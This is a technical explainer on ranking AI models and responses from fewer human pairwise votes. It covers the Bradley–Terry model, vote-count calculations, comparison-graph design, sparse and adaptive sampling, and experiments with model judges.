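# Ranking AI Outputs with Fewer Human Comparisons by Clustering and Sparse Sampling

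## Why ranking outputs by human comparison is expensive

In human preference evaluation, people judge AI systems by looking at two outputs and saying which is better. Developers and researchers rely on it where no answer key exists, as with essays, advice, pictures or open-ended chat, and they combine many judgements into a ranking. Whatever they rank is an *item*. A *rater* is a person who judges, and one rater's judgement of which of two items is better is a *pairwise comparison*, or *vote*.

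The items being ranked can be single responses, such as fifty answers a language model writes to the same prompt. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), for example, 51 lawyers judged answers of differing quality to 30 tasks. They gave 1,530 pairwise preferences and 1,539 rubric scores, and their time was worth about $48,500.

The items being ranked can also be whole models, which raters judge only by their responses. Each vote then compares two responses to one prompt, but the evaluator wants to know which model is better across all the prompts people might write. A model that is better overall still loses on many prompts, so single votes are noisy even when every rater is careful.

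### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Scoring fifty responses takes only fifty judgments from each rater, and a numerical score carries more information than a choice between two responses. But raters do not share a scale. One rater's 7 is another's 5, and the same rater's standard for a 7 can shift within an afternoon.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested numerical scoring against pairwise comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people, some of whom typed in numbers while the rest picked one item from each pair. They then converted the typed numbers into choices so that the two groups' results could be compared. People who estimated distances between cities as numbers put 46% of pairs in the wrong order, while people who picked the larger distance were wrong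 on 17%. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 18% and 6%. Advertising taglines have no right answer, so for those they measured disagreement among raters, which was nearly the same for both methods, at 31% and 29%. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks, although the comparing group saw the questions in pairs and so probably had fewer answers to give.

Judging AI output is more like judging taglines than circles, so that narrow gap is a reason for caution. Newer evidence on matters of taste is more favorable to comparison. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by both comparison and rating, with five experts for each category of painting. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 when they compared paintings and 0.697 when they rated them. The eight participants in *Modeling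 Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also agreed with each other more when they compared than when they rated.

A comparison doesn't show whether the better item is any good, so Zhao and colleagues had to add ratings back to set the scale. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The raters' standard rose while the order of the models stayed the same, which supports ranking by comparison but not using the ranking to judge whether outputs are acceptable.

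Those votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and started collecting votes in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, reads the answers of two unnamed models side by side, and then picks the better one, declares a tie or rejects both as bad. The site names the models only after the visitor votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparison because they could not hold a large crowd to one grading rubric. The project later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

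### From votes to a ranking

The simplest way to rank items is by *average win rate*, the mean probability that an item beats each of the others. It is close to the Borda count in voting theory, where a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter places lower. It requires a win probability for every pair. An evaluator who only counts wins in the existing votes will overrate an item that faced weak opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point this out in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of Arena.

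The usual remedy is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each item $i$ a single score $s_i$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

so that the logarithm of the odds that $i$ beats $j$ equals the difference of their scores. Take three responses, A, B and C, with scores 1.0, 0.6 and 0. A beats B with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, about 60%. B beats C about 65% of the time, and A beats C about 73%. The average win rates come to 66%, 52% and 31%, in the same order as the scores, and whenever the model holds exactly the two orders agree. Only differences matter (adding 5 to all three scores changes nothing), so the evaluator pins one score at zero and has a computer find the values of the others under which the recorded votes are most probable. LMArena released the code with which it does this for its own leaderboards.

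The model also reduces the number of votes needed, because odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If the odds of A over B are about 1.5 to 1 and those of B over C are about 1.8 to 1, the odds of A over C are about 2.7 to 1, or 73%, without anyone comparing A with C. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) offers a justification for the model, which is the simplest for paired comparisons under plausible constraints and by one explicit measure of simplicity. The simplest model can still be wrong, since near-copies and cyclical judgements can both break the assumption of one score per item.

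A rater who cannot choose may declare a tie, which the plain Bradley–Terry model does not allow for. Many evaluators count a tie as half a win for each side, which pulls the two scores together. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) instead uses extensions of the model that give ties their own probability. In one, the Rao–Kupper model, an item wins only if its advantage exceeds a threshold, and otherwise the result is a tie. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) questions whether a tie is evidence of equal strength, since two unequal models can both do well on an easy prompt.

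### How many pairs, and how many votes for each

Each of $n$ items can meet $n-1$ others. That tally includes every meeting twice, once from each side, so the number of distinct pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

Ten items make 45 pairs, and 65 items make 2,080. Doubling the number of items roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Zhao and colleagues studied fifty paintings in each category, which made 1,225 pairs per category. They judged this too many for their experts and settled for 612.

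One vote per pair would settle very little, because raters disagree. How many votes a pair needs depends on how lopsided the preference is. Let $p$ be the probability that a vote goes to the better item. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, defines the *preference margin* as

$$\delta = p - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

so a 60% preference has a margin of 0.10. The number of votes then follows from the ordinary binomial test, the one a statistician would use to check whether a coin is fair.

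Suppose $n$ is now the number of independent votes on one pair, with no ties. If the two items are equally good, each item's share of the votes has a mean of one half and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 / n} = 1/(2\sqrt{n})$. A difference is significant at the 5% level only when the observed share is more than 1.960 standard deviations from one half, because chance alone produces a gap that large one time in twenty.

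Now suppose that the true preference is $\tfrac12 + \delta$. The observed share scatters around that value with nearly the same spread, and one time in ten it falls short by more than 1.282 standard deviations. For the test to have 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the difference, the true preference must therefore lie $1.960 + 1.282$ standard deviations above one half:

$$\delta = \frac{1.960 + 1.282}{2\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad n = \frac{(1.960 + 1.282)^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}.$$

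A 60% preference needs about 263 votes and a 55% preference about 1,050. Halving the margin quadruples the votes needed, because the margin is squared in the denominator. A 51% preference needs more than 26,000 votes. The top two models on Arena's list in November 2026 were that close, with a gap of seven rating points, which is a preference of about 51% on the Elo scale used in chess.

The derivation simplifies by using the same spread for both cases, which has little effect on the result. The fuller formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives 259 votes for a 60% preference, and its continuity correction adds ten. Other simplifications make the rule underestimate the votes needed. Lee discards ties and calls the result a best case. If one vote in three is a tie, getting 1,050 decisive votes requires about 1,575 votes in total.

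The 5% level also applies to each pair separately. Testing 45 pairs of equally good items would produce about two false positives. An evaluator who wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive can divide the 5% by 45, but detecting a 60% preference then takes about 516 votes instead of 263.

### The total, and where it can come down

If every pair gets its own test, the total cost is the number of pairs times the votes per pair.

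| Items | Pairs | Votes if every preference is 60% | Votes if every preference is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | about 12,000 | about 47,000 |
| 65 | 2,080 | about 547,000 | about 2.2 million |
| 427 | 90,951 | about 24 million | about 96 million |

The bottom right figure is ten times the number of votes behind Arena's text leaderboard. It also exceeds the 82 million votes that Arena reported for its whole platform in June 2026. Even the top row is a lot of work when the responses take long to read. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) spent 419 seconds on one careful choice between two long responses. At that pace, 12,000 votes take about 1,400 hours.

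Real margins vary, and an 80% preference shows up within about 30 votes. *Active Evaluation* (Mohankumar and Khapra, 2022) gives a sense of how much this matters. It reports how many votes it takes to find just the best of several text-generating systems when every pair is compared equally often. One machine-translation dataset with 14 systems required 2,837 votes. Another required 24,647, although it had only 7 systems and so less than a quarter as many pairs.

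Margins also tend to shrink as the number of items grows. If ten items are spread evenly over a Bradley–Terry range from 0 to 2, neighbours in the ranking differ by a margin of about 0.055, which takes about 860 votes to detect. With twenty items over the same range, the margin falls to about 0.026 and takes about 3,800 votes to detect. Comparing only neighbours therefore avoids the quadratic number of pairs but still requires many votes when there are many items.

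Several methods reduce the total number of votes, and each relies on an assumption. In *sparse sampling*, an evaluator collects votes on only a small share of the pairs and assumes that the missing results follow from the ones collected. In a variant, *adaptive sampling*, the evaluator uses the votes already cast to choose the next pair, assuming that early votes are a fair guide to where doubt remains. An evaluator can also rank fewer items by grouping similar ones into a *cluster* and judging one *representative*, assuming that raters would have judged the other members much the same. Choosing prompts on which two models differ more visibly reduces the votes needed for each pair, provided that a lead on those prompts carries over to the prompts that matter.

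Finally, votes on one pair can inform the estimates for others through a model such as Bradley–Terry, if a single score per item predicts the outcome of every pair. Arena relies heavily on this. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a new model can enter the leaderboard once its rating has stabilised and it has at least 1,000 votes in total across all opponents. That is slightly fewer than the binomial test requires for a single pair at a 55% win rate.

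## Recovering a full ranking from a sparse set of comparisons

A new model needs 1,000 votes to join Arena's leaderboard. Even if those votes compare it with only a handful of the 426 other models, the leaderboard can still rank it against all of them. The accuracy of its Bradley–Terry score depends on the *comparison graph*, a network of items in which a link joins any two that voters have compared.

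### Fitting scores to the votes

Write $m_{ij}$ for the number of votes on items $i$ and $j$, $w_{ij}$ for the number that $i$ won, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If the votes are independent, the probability of the whole record, called the *likelihood*, is

$$L(s) = \prod_{i<j} \sigma(s_i - s_j)^{w_{ij}}\,\sigma(s_j - s_i)^{w_{ji}}.$$

A pair without votes has both exponents at zero, so it drops out of the product. *Maximum likelihood* means choosing the scores that make $L$ as large as possible. At that point every item satisfies

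$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j m_{ij}\,\sigma(\hat s_i - \hat s_j).$$

The left side is the number of votes the item won. The right side is the number the fitted scores predict it would win against the opponents it met. This corrects for weak opposition, because the fitted scores already predict most wins over low-scoring items.

These equations determine a full ranking only if the graph is *connected*, meaning that a path of links joins any two items. Suppose raters compared only A with B and C with D. Adding 5 to the scores of both C and D wouldn't change the predicted result of either comparison, so the votes don't determine whether that pair ranks above or below A and B.

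Even when the comparison graph is connected, the Bradley-Terry model may have no finite best-fitting scores. If an item has won every vote, raising its score always makes the observed votes more probable, so its estimated score grows without limit. For the same reason, the estimated score of an item that has lost every vote falls without limit. Ford proved the exact condition for a finite solution in 1957, and Han, Luo and Xu (2026) restate it in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. If an arrow is drawn from the winner to the loser of each vote, a unique finite solution exists if and only if every item can be reached from every other by following the arrows.

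Yan, Xu and Yang (2011), in *Grouped Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model*, encountered this problem with the 2010 season of American college football, in which 120 teams played 684 games among themselves. They had to remove Texas Christian and Auburn, which had won every game, and San Jose State, which had lost every game. Oregon had lost only to Auburn, so removing Auburn left Oregon unbeaten, and they had to remove it too. The same then happened to Stanford, which had lost only to Oregon.

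The same thing happens easily with few votes. If raters prefer one of two items 90% of the time, ten votes on that pair have a 35% chance of coming out 10–0. In a chain of comparisons, a single 10–0 result leaves the fit without a finite solution.

The usual remedy is to penalize large scores. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) ranks a language model's responses by comparing them along random *spanning trees*, which connect $n$ items with the minimum of $n-1$ links. A tree with one judgement per link never satisfies Ford's condition, so the method subtracts a multiple of the sum of squared scores from the log-likelihood. This keeps the scores finite, but how far an unbeaten item leads depends on the strength of the penalty.

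### Votes as electrical resistance

A finite solution can still be a very imprecise one. The easiest way to see how precision depends on the graph is to replace it with an electrical circuit. Give each link with $m$ votes a resistance of $1/m$. Resistances in series add up, and extra routes in parallel lower the total. The *effective resistance* $R_{ij}$ is what a meter would show between items $i$ and $j$ with the whole network in place. When the items are nearly equal in strength,

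$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat s_i - \hat s_j) \approx 4R_{ij}.$$

The 4 is the reciprocal of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12$, the variance of a single vote that is equally likely to go either way. For two items with $m$ direct votes and no indirect comparisons linking them, the formula gives a variance of $4/m$.

In an example with three items and 100 votes on each pair, A beats B 60 times, B beats C 65 times, and A beats C 64 times. The indirect route through B gives A a 74% chance of beating C, while the direct votes give 64%. The maximum likelihood estimate is about 67%. It is closer to the direct figure because the direct route has half the resistance of the indirect one and so gets twice the weight.

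The matrix behind this picture is the graph's *Laplacian*, $\mathbf{L}$. Its diagonal entry for item $i$ is the total number of votes on that item, and its entry for two different items is $-m_{ij}$. For any list of numbers $v$, one per item,

$$v^{\top}\mathbf{L}v = \sum_{i<j} m_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2.$$

The vector $v$ represents a pattern of errors in the scores. The larger this sum, the more evidence the votes provide against that pattern. If $v$ raises every score equally, the sum is zero. The second-smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, is the smallest sum for any $v$ of length one whose entries average to zero, so it corresponds to the error pattern that is hardest to detect from the votes. It is zero exactly when the graph splits into separate pieces. The effective resistances are computed from the same matrix as $R_{ij} = (e_i-e_j)^{\top}\mathbf{L}^{\dagger}(e_i-e_j)$, where $\mathbf{L}^{\dagger}$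 is the pseudo-inverse and $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere.

Chen (2023) proved in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* that, with enough votes, the error of maximum likelihood on each pair comes close to the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest error possible for unbiased estimates. Effective resistance determines this bound, so it is the right quantity to look at. The remaining gap between the error and the bound grows as the compared pairs become more lopsided.

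### Eight items and a fixed number of votes

Suppose an evaluator has eight nearly equal items and can collect $7m$ votes. In a chain, raters compare the first item with the second, the second with the third, and so on. Each of the seven links gets $m$ votes and has resistance $1/m$, so the resistance between the two ends is $7/m$ and the variance of their score difference is $28/m$.

In a star, raters compare one central item with each of the other seven. Any two outer items are two links apart, so the estimated difference between them has a variance of $8/m$.

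Spreading the votes evenly over all 28 pairs gives each pair only $m/4$ votes, but it connects each pair by one direct route, six routes through a third item, and longer ones. In a complete graph of $n$ items with $c$ votes per link, the effective resistance between any two items is $2/(nc)$. With eight items and $m/4$ votes per link, this is $2/(8\cdot m/4) = 1/m$, so the variance is $4/m$ for every pair. The variance is seven times as large between the chain's ends and twice as large between the star's outer items. Neighbours in the chain also have a variance of $4/m$, so the chain is no better even for them.

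With $m = 100$, or 700 votes in total, the standard error of a score difference is 0.20 when the votes are spread evenly. For the difference between the two ends of the chain, it is 0.53, which is larger than the score gap of about 0.4 that corresponds to a 60% preference.

Other designs fall between these, and some come close to the even spread with about half the pairs.

| How raters compare eight items | Pairs used | Variance for the worst pair, relative to the even spread |
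|---|---|---|
| Chain | 7 | 7.0 |
| Two groups of four, complete inside, one link between them | 13 | 3.7 |
| Ring | 8 | 2.3 |
| Star | 7 | 2.0 |
| Each item meets three others, like the corners of a cube | 12 | 1.4 |
| Two groups of four, complete inside, each item also meeting one counterpart | 16 | 1.3 |
| Two groups of four, every item meeting all of the other group and none of its own | 16 | 1.1 |
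| Even spread | 28 | 1.0 |

All of this assumes that the items are nearly equal in strength. When votes on a pair split 90 to 10, each vote carries about a third as much information as a vote on an even pair. A star is therefore a poor choice when the central item is far weaker or stronger than the rest, as happens when evaluators compare every new model with one ageing baseline.

### Bounds for any number of items

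*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) bounds the squared error of the estimated scores, summed over all $n$ items, when raters cast $N$ votes. If the true scores stay within a fixed range, the expected error of maximum likelihood is at most a constant times $n/\lambda_2$. The eigenvalues of the Laplacian add up to $2N$ and one of them is zero, so $\lambda_2$ cannot exceed $2N/(n-1)$, and the error bound is at best of order $n^2/N$. A matching lower bound shows that no choice of comparisons or estimation method can improve on that order in the worst case.

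The complete graph and the star both reach it, as does the *complete bipartite* graph, in which every item in one group is compared with every item in another (the last sparse row of the table). *Expanders* also reach it and are the most useful for large $n$. Each item in an expander has only a few links, but no large set of items is connected to the rest by only a few. Chains, rings and "barbells" (two complete halves with one link between them) have a worst-case error of at least order $n^3/N$.

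The error per item is about $n/N$ for a good design and at least $n^2/N$ for a chain. When the number of items doubles, keeping the same precision per item takes twice as many votes with a good design and at least four times as many with a chain. The number of votes also roughly quadruples when every pair is tested separately, so a poorly structured sparse design can lose all the savings from testing fewer pairs.

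Shah and colleagues also tested five designs on people. The three tasks were to compare the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs, and the distances between cities. For each task, they recruited 140 workers on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each worker to one design. Each estimate pooled five workers' answers. The complete graph generally did best and the chain worst, as the theory predicts. These tasks have right answers, and the researchers warn that real judgements can depart from the model enough to change the outcome.

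### How few random pairs are enough

The simplest way to get a graph without bottlenecks is to draw pairs at random. A well-mixed random graph has so many routes between distant items that nearly all the resistance between two items lies in the links next to them. Precision then depends mostly on how many votes each item has. A balanced design, which gives every item the same number of opponents, does slightly better than drawing pairs purely at random, which leaves some items with few links.

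Chance can also leave an item with none. If an evaluator draws $M$ pairs at random, each draw misses a given item with probability $1-2/n$, so all $M$ draws miss it with probability of about $e^{-2M/n}$. The expected number of items that no pair touches is

$$n\,e^{-2M/n},$$

which falls to one when $M = \tfrac12 n\ln n$. Untouched items are the last obstacle to a connected graph, so below that number the graph probably has gaps. At $n \ln n$ pairs the expected number of untouched items is only $1/n$. For Arena's 427 models, $n\ln n$ is about 2,600 pairs, or 2.8% of the 90,951 possible. A spanning tree would need only 426, but the extra pairs also provide the parallel routes that keep the error down.

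*Analysis of Crowdsourced Sampling Strategies for HodgeRank with Sparse Random Graphs* (2015) distinguishes drawing pairs with replacement, where a pair can be drawn again, from drawing them without replacement. The choice hardly matters at this level of sparsity, because only about 37 of 2,600 draws with replacement from 90,951 pairs would be repeats.

Real evaluations rarely draw every pair with equal probability, since popular or new models get more votes. Much of the theory assumes a random graph all the same, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes in its review of the field. Han and colleagues dropped the assumption. For any connected design with a large enough $\lambda_2$ and a bounded range of scores, they proved that, up to a constant and with high probability, the error on every pair is at most

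$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}.$$

The first term depends on the pair, while the second depends on the worst bottleneck anywhere in the graph. If the design includes each pair with its own probability, the scores can be recovered as long as the smallest probability is somewhat above $\log n/n$, the threshold at which a random graph with equal edge probabilities becomes connected. Extra votes on popular pairs don't weaken this guarantee.

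An evaluator may prefer to compare only items they already think are close, since votes on lopsided pairs carry less information. Chen studied $n$ items arranged on a line, with each item compared only to those within $r$ places of it. The ordinary chain is the case $r = 1$. Once $r$ reaches about $\sqrt n$, distant items are nearly as easy to rank against each other as close ones. With 400 items, that means comparing each with the 20 on either side, or about a tenth of all pairs.

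All these guarantees assume that each item has a single score. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) replaces Bradley–Terry with a weaker assumption, that a higher-ranked item is at least as likely to beat any third item as a lower-ranked one is. Suppose that the better item wins 60% of votes in every pair, however far apart the two are. In a star, every outer item ranked above the centre then beats it 60% of the time, so even unlimited votes can't determine the order of those items, and Bradley–Terry would rate them as equal. Pananjady and colleagues proved that many common connected designs have this weakness if the placement of the items is unlucky. Assigning items to places in the design at random restores recovery for many of them, with an error that depends on how many opponents each item has. This random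 assignment requires no extra comparisons, but it can't reveal cyclical judgements, which are undetectable in a design without loops.

### Dense groups with few links between them

Items often already fall into groups, such as models from one developer or responses in one style. Comparisons within a group may be easier to collect, but a precise ranking also needs enough comparisons between groups. In the eight-item table, a single link between two groups of four makes the variance for the worst pair 3.7 times that of the even spread. With the same total number of votes, the ratio falls to 1.3 if each item is also compared with one counterpart in the other group.

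Yan and colleagues analysed two such designs to find when the designs recover the scores as the number of items grows but the number of votes per pair stays small.

In the denser design, the groups form a line, and raters compare all pairs of items within each group and between neighboring groups. With $K$ equal groups, this uses a fraction $2/K$ of the pairs that cross groups, or a quarter for eight groups. The scores are recoverable if the number of groups stays fixed and the items are not too unequal. Specifically, $M/\tau$ must grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of items, where $M$ is the largest ratio of $e^{s_i}$ to $e^{s_j}$ (the odds that the strongest item beats the weakest) and $\tau$ is roughly the smallest group's share of the items.

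The sparser design resembles a sports league, with at most a fixed number of outside opponents for each item. Recovery then requires the following:

- Any two items in a group share a fixed fraction of the group as common opponents.
- Any two groups are linked directly or through one other group, and the number of votes on each such link grows in proportion to the size of the smallest group.
- The groups are of broadly similar size, and their number grows more slowly than the square of that size.
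- $M^2$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{g/\log g}$, where $g$ is the size of the smallest group.

The requirement on votes between groups matters most in practice. Adding more items to each group without adding votes between groups leaves the groups' relative positions as uncertain as before.

Simulations by Yan and colleagues show that an evaluator could easily overlook the uncertainty caused by having few comparisons between groups. With 101 equally strong items in about five groups and one vote per compared pair, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true score 95% of the time in the denser design but only 81% of the time in the sparser one. In the sparser design, coverage was 68% for an item at the far end of the line of groups from the reference item. The formula for these intervals used only the number of votes on each item and ignored how few comparisons linked the groups. Yan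 and colleagues got realistic variances when they instead inverted the full information matrix, which for near-equal items is the Laplacian divided by four.

Items of unequal strength cause a more obvious failure. In the denser design with about ten groups, 5% of simulated datasets had no finite solution when the strongest item had 10 to 1 odds of beating the weakest, and 88% had none when the odds were 100 to 1.

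### New pairs or repeated votes

If raters share the same scores and disagree only by chance, collecting votes on new pairs is at least as good as repeating old ones. In the eight-item example, the even spread had a quarter as many votes per pair as the chain and a smaller error. Repeats are useful mainly for measuring the margin on one particular pair, or for checking the model against it.

The answer changes when raters really want different things. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A to B with log-odds of 1.5, so each would choose A 82% of the time. The other 40% prefer B with log-odds of 3, so each would choose B 95% of the time. With one vote from each rater, A wins 51% of the votes, and asking more raters only makes that figure more certain. Yet the average log-odds are $0.6\times1.5 - 0.4\times3 = -0.3$, which favours B. The minority's stronger preference barely shows in single votes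 because each vote counts the same, however strong the preference behind it.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) derives how many repeated votes per pair are needed to rank models by average utility. Each combination of a user and a task is a context, and each model has a utility between 0 and 1 in each context. Within a context, votes follow a Bradley–Terry model with a known scale, and the evaluator can ask for $d$ votes on the same pair. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference in average utility between any two models.

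The obvious method estimates the utility difference in each context by maximum likelihood, clips it to the possible range, and averages over contexts. It can need on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ votes per context, because clipping biases the estimates by up to about $1/\sqrt d$ and averaging over more contexts doesn't remove that bias.

Better methods need only on the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$. One of them replaces the usual estimate from $W$ wins in $d$ votes, $\log\frac{W}{d-W}$, with

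$$H_W - H_{d-W}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k,$$

and divides by the known scale. The bias of this version shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. In the example with A and B, it still puts A first with four votes per rater and puts B first with five.

Aiyer and Shao also proved that no method can do better than $\log(1/\Delta)$ in the worst case. If a rater chooses A with probability $p$, the probability of any particular sequence of $d$ votes is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $d$. So if the values of $p$ in two populations of raters have the same first $d$ moments, the populations produce identical data, however many raters take part. The log-odds are not a polynomial in $p$, so the two populations' average log-odds can still have opposite signs.

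That limit applies to the number of repeats an evaluator must be able to request, but the average can be much smaller. Another method stops collecting votes at a random point in each context and gives extra weight to the few long runs, so it uses a constant number of votes per context on average. In simulations with $\Delta$ between 0.06 and 0.002, that average ranged from 1 to 2.24.

Two assumptions limit how far this carries over to real raters. The repeated votes must be independent, but someone who sees the same two answers again will probably remember their first verdict. An evaluator could generate fresh answers to the same prompt, though raters would then have more to read. The evaluator must also want to know average utility. Anyone who only wants to know which model wins more often can take one vote per person. Arena's data suit that aim better, since its January 2024 dataset had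 about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

### Earlier experiments with model judges

Most experiments that remove comparisons from a full set and check how the ranking changes have used models as judges, because a complete set of human votes is expensive. These experiments are useful as historical background, but they measure what share of pairs a ranking needs, and a model judge usually gives only one judgement per pair.

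In *Sparse Pairwise Re-ranking with Pre-trained Transformers* (2022), Gienapp, Fröbe and colleagues re-ranked the top 50 documents for each search query. The language model duoT5 judged which of two documents was more relevant. Its answer could depend on which document came first, so a full set of comparisons included both orders of every pair, or 2,450 comparisons per query. On the main dataset, using about 30% of these comparisons gave a ranking that was not significantly worse than using all of them. Using about 10% lowered the quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.04.

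Gienapp and colleagues got that result only by taking an existing ranking and comparing each document with, for example, every seventh one below it. With randomly chosen pairs, they needed 65% to 100% of all pairs, depending on how they turned judgements into a ranking. Comparing only documents close together in the existing ranking usually did worse than choosing pairs at random. Bradley–Terry fitting needed half the pairs even with the best design, and all of them with random choice. The researchers attribute this to the inconsistency of the judge, duoT5, which kept the same preference in only a third to a half of cases when they swapped the order of two documents. The Bradley–Terry fit also used only the direction of each judgement, not duoT5's confidence in it.

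Later work reported larger savings. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Raina and colleagues, 2024) found that, with many candidate texts, as few as 2% of comparisons performed about as well as all of them. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) better isolated the effect of the graph's shape by keeping the total number of comparisons fixed and spreading them over fewer pairs. When those pairs formed a spanning tree, which used 4.4% of all possible pairs, the ranking had a correlation of 0.613 with the one from the full design. The correlation rose above 0.8 once the graph was modestly denser, which fits the resistance picture.

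Agreement with the ranking from the full set is a weak test if the judge is wrong. In *LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) had a model compare 16 summaries of each text for coherence. Using 8 of the 16 summaries, they got the same order as the full set on 95.5% of pairs. Agreement with human labels was 70.6% with 8 summaries and 70.9% with all 16. Most of the remaining disagreement with the human labels came from the judge, so more comparisons by the same model could hardly reduce it.

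## Choosing the next comparison from the votes already cast

A fixed design collects the same number of votes on each pair it compares, although a pair that raters can hardly tell apart may need hundreds of times as many as a pair they separate easily. An evaluator who reads the results as they arrive can stop collecting votes on the easy pairs and use the remaining votes on the hard ones. The savings depend on the goal, and the largest in the literature, which come from looking for the single best item, don't carry over to ranking all the items.

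### Sorting a short list

If raters never disagreed or contradicted themselves, they could rank responses with a standard sorting method such as *merge sort*. With eight responses, a rater first makes four comparisons, which give four ordered lists of two, and then merges the lists two at a time. Suppose the rater is merging the list A, D with the list B, C. The rater compares the top items, A and B, and A wins. B then beats D, and C beats D, so the merged list is A, B, C, D. The rater doesn't need to compare A with C, because A beat B and B had already beaten C.

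Merging two lists of two takes at most three comparisons, and merging two lists of four takes at most seven. Merge sort can therefore rank eight responses with at most $4 + 2\cdot 3 + 7 = 17$ comparisons, although they form 28 pairs. For $n$ responses, it needs about $n\log_2 n$ comparisons. It needs at most 237 for 50 responses, which form 1,225 pairs, and at most 3,332 for Arena's 427 models, which form 90,951. No method can do much better. Eight items have 40,320 possible orders, and a comparison can't be guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining orders, so any method sometimes needs at least 16 comparisons.

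Real raters disagree, so each of those comparisons takes many votes. Suppose 60% of raters favour the better item in every pair. For all 17 results to be right nine times out of ten, each can have only about a 0.6% chance of being wrong, which means taking the majority of about 150 votes per comparison. The sort then takes about 2,600 votes. Testing all 28 pairs separately to the same standard would take about 4,900, so sorting saves a little under half. The saving grows with the number of items, but so does the damage from a mistake, because merge sort never rechecks a pair and uses each result to place other items. If judgements form cycles, the final order can even depend on the items' starting order.

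Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, reduced this risk for rankings made by a language model, which can attach a probability to each verdict. Their search method, PairS, is a merge sort that keeps alternative orders when a verdict is uncertain. Suppose it is merging A into a list where B beats C with a probability of 60%, and A beats B with a probability of 52%. Plain merge sort puts A first and stops. PairS also keeps the alternative in which B comes first, which requires comparing A with C. It scores each order by multiplying the probabilities for neighbouring items. If C beats A with a probability of 80%, the order B, C, A scores $0.60 \times 0.80 = 0.48$. The order A, B, C scores $0.52 \times 0.60 = 0.31$, so PairS drops it.

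The extra search can raise the number of comparisons from about $n\log n$ towards $n^2$. For large sets, Liu and colleagues therefore sort only a sample and place each remaining item by binary search, starting with the middle item of the sample. With 31 items in the sample, five comparisons are enough to find the two sampled items a new item falls between, or to place it at either end. The number of comparisons then grows in proportion to $n$, but items that land in the same gap stay unordered. Human raters give a verdict without a probability, so using PairS with people would require several votes on each pair.

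### Dropping items whose place is settled

Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, designed a procedure for noisy votes. It ranks items by average win rate and doesn't assume that the win probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model or any other pattern. To find the top $k$ of $n$ items, an evaluator works in rounds:

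1. Each item whose place is still open meets one opponent, drawn at random from all the other items.
2. The evaluator updates that item's share of wins.
3. An item joins the top group once its share is more than $4\alpha_t$ above that of the item currently in place $k+1$. It joins the bottom group once its share is more than $4\alpha_t$ below that of the item currently in place $k$.
4. Items that have joined a group get no more rounds of their own, though they can still serve as opponents. The procedure ends when no item's place is open.

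The safety margin shrinks as the number of rounds, $t$, grows:

$$\alpha_t = \sqrt{\frac{\log\big(125\,n\,\log(1.12\,t)/\varepsilon\big)}{t}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of a wrong result that the evaluator accepts. For a full ranking, an item's place is settled only when its share is clear of the neighbours on both sides.

Write $\tau_i$ for the average win rate of the item in place $i$, and $d_i$ for that item's distance from the boundary. For an item in the top $k$, $d_i$ is its lead over the item in place $k+1$. For any other item, it is how far the item trails the one in place $k$. Heckel and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, finding the top $k$ takes a number of comparisons proportional to

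$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{d_i^2}.$$

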